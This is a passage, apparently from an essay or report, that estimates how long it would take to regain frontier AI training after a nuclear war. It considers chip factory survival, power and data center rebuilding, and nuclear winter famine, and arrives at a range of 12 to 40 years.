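After a large nuclear exchange with little climate cooling, a neutral country with a big data center could start training within months. The combatants would first need to restore power to a site, gather chips and assemble a team, which could take one to three years. Training would then take several more months. If East Asian chip factories escaped attack but stood idle for two years, the world's stock of chips could recover after about three years at the earliest. Data centers and their power supplies would take longer, so five years is an optimistic estimate for passing the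 old frontier. If the factories were lost, survivors would have to rely on older factories and better algorithms. In the earlier example, regaining the old frontier took about ten years with slow research and a tenth of the pre-war compute. Replacing the toolmakers could add another decade or more.

A severe nuclear winter would delay some stages more than others. A region with spare hydroelectric power could keep a few servers running throughout, and a government with enough food might train a model during the famine, but most rebuilding would have to wait for better harvests. The range of 12 to 40 years comes from adding about seven years of famine to the times for a large exchange with little cooling, and some extra time at the upper end for lost workers and equipment. It does not apply if industry collapses everywhere.
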